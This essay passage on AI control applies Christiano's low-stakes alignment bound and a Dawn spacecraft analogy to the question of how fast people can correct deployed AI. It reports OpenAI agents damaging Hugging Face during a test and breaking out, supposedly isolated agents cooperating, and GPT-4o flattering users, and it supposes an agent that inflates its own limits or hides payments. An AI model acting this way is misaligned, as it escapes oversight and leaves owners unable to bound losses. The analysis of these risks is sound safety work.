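Perseverance's Onboard Planner, which JPL spent about seven years preparing, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. Mythos-level models fit less well, because Anthropic released one to the public less than four months after its own staff began using Mythos Preview widely. But one fast release does not refute the theory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reasonably argues that a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

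In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes both that AI will be adopted slowly and that controlling it is enough without aligning it. The attack on Hugging Face raises a further problem, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption helps protect against an AI that misbehaves in a job it was given, such as running a power grid, but much less against one that breaks out and acts where nobody chose to use it.

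### When can people correct mistakes in time?

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) gives an exact condition for learning from mistakes safely. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of the AI's decisions matters much, so that people care only about its average performance over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that makes the decisions its developers intend, within a bound of this form:

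total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most damage any one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it.

The refund agent can issue at most 20 refunds a night, of up to $50 each, so ρk would be $1,000 if the developer could retrain it every morning. If we set the constant to 1 for simplicity, the bound is as follows.

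| Time in use | Refunds | Bound on average loss per refund |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nights | 400 | $50 |
| One year | 7,300 | $11.70 |
| Ten years | 73,000 | $3.70 |

After 20 nights the bound is useless because no refund can cost more than $50 anyway, but it keeps falling as the agent learns from its mistakes. Changes in customers' behavior matter less than they would with a fixed model because the agent will adapt, though it may do badly for a while first.

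Mathematicians can prove such a bound for simple learning problems. Christiano only expects something similar to hold for neural networks, including language models. The developer also has to score the decisions correctly, which is harder than counting satisfied users. OpenAI learned this when GPT-4o flattered its users.

The biggest condition is that the AI cannot quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. Yudkowsky expects this to stop being true, so Christiano's definition does not refute the first-critical-try argument, and it was not meant to. It separates the part of alignment that developers can solve by correcting mistakes from the part that involves catastrophes.

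Christiano also warns that a low-stakes world can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Suppose that every month the shop's agent recommends raising its refund limit by 5%, and the manager always agrees. In five years the limit grows from $50 to $934. No single increase was dangerous, and the manager could have reversed any of them. The shop needs a fixed ceiling as well as a check on each change.

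### What Dawn had that AI might not

Dawn succeeded on its first attempt at things no spacecraft had done, but some of these firsts were less new than they sound. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests judging how much of a "first" an attempt is by how different it is from all earlier attempts put together. By the time Dawn entered orbit around Vesta, it had been thrusting for hundreds of days, and entering orbit mostly meant more thrusting. The descent through Vesta's uneven gravity was more of a first.

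Four advantages helped Dawn succeed. Developers can build some of them into an AI deployment.

| Advantage | What Dawn had | Can developers provide it for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Equations that predicted how thrust and gravity would move the spacecraft | Not yet |
| Spares | Three engines, with other spare equipment | Partly |
| Time to correct | Slow maneuvers and a 28-day margin for missed thrust | Yes, as long as the AI cannot get around the limits |
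| No opponent | Nothing at Vesta or Ceres was trying to defeat it | Not by design alone |

Dawn's engineers could rehearse the descent in simulations and correct their plans as they measured Vesta's gravity because the physics was known. But predictions can be wrong even when the physics is well understood. Michael Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that the designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954, expected 6 megatons and got 15. They had thought one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

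AI developers have no comparable equations for predicting what a model will do. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that researchers cannot tell how much progress they are making without a way to test their ideas on the real problem. Better methods for reading a model's internal activity could change this. One commenter on the 2026 essay hopes such methods will catch a critical failure early enough to make it an ordinary one.

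Spares let Dawn recover from faults in flight. Similarly, an AI developer can keep an older model or trained staff ready to take over, which is cheap and sensible. Extra copies of the same model are much less useful because they can fail in the same way, as Ariane 5's backup unit did. AI systems meant to check one another might also cooperate, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did.

**Time to correct** is probably the most valuable advantage that developers can provide, because it helps even with failures they did not foresee. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the whole dispute as a question of speed: a system is in trouble when it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. As a rough rule:

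damage per hour × hours to notice and stop it ≤ the loss people can afford

If an agent can pay out at most $100 an hour and its owner needs ten hours to notice a fault and stop it, the owner must be able to afford a $1,000 loss. The owner can reduce that figure by lowering the limit or checking more often. If the agent could change the limit or hide its payments, the loss could exceed $1,000.

An AI that defends a computer network may have to act within seconds, and a company may drop a delay if its competitors do not have one. But developers can slow down many other uses of AI, including refunds, software changes and scientific experiments, and the delay would do little harm compared with a serious failure.

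The advantage that matters most for Yudkowsky's argument is that Dawn had no opponent. Its team could measure Vesta's gravity from a high orbit and trust the result lower down, because the gravity would not change in response to their plans. Most AI systems have human opponents, such as fraudsters and hackers, and developers can prepare for them by paying people to attack the system and by setting strict limits. The AI itself is an opponent only if alignment has failed, but the trial is meant to test whether it has.

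A low-stakes trial can be good preparation for a more important job if external limits restrict the damage and the AI cannot defeat them. Developers can then widen those limits gradually and may never need to move suddenly to high-stakes use. No trial can provide this preparation for an AI that can defeat every limit. Developers would need strong independent evidence about its goals before running it, and they do not yet know how to get that evidence.
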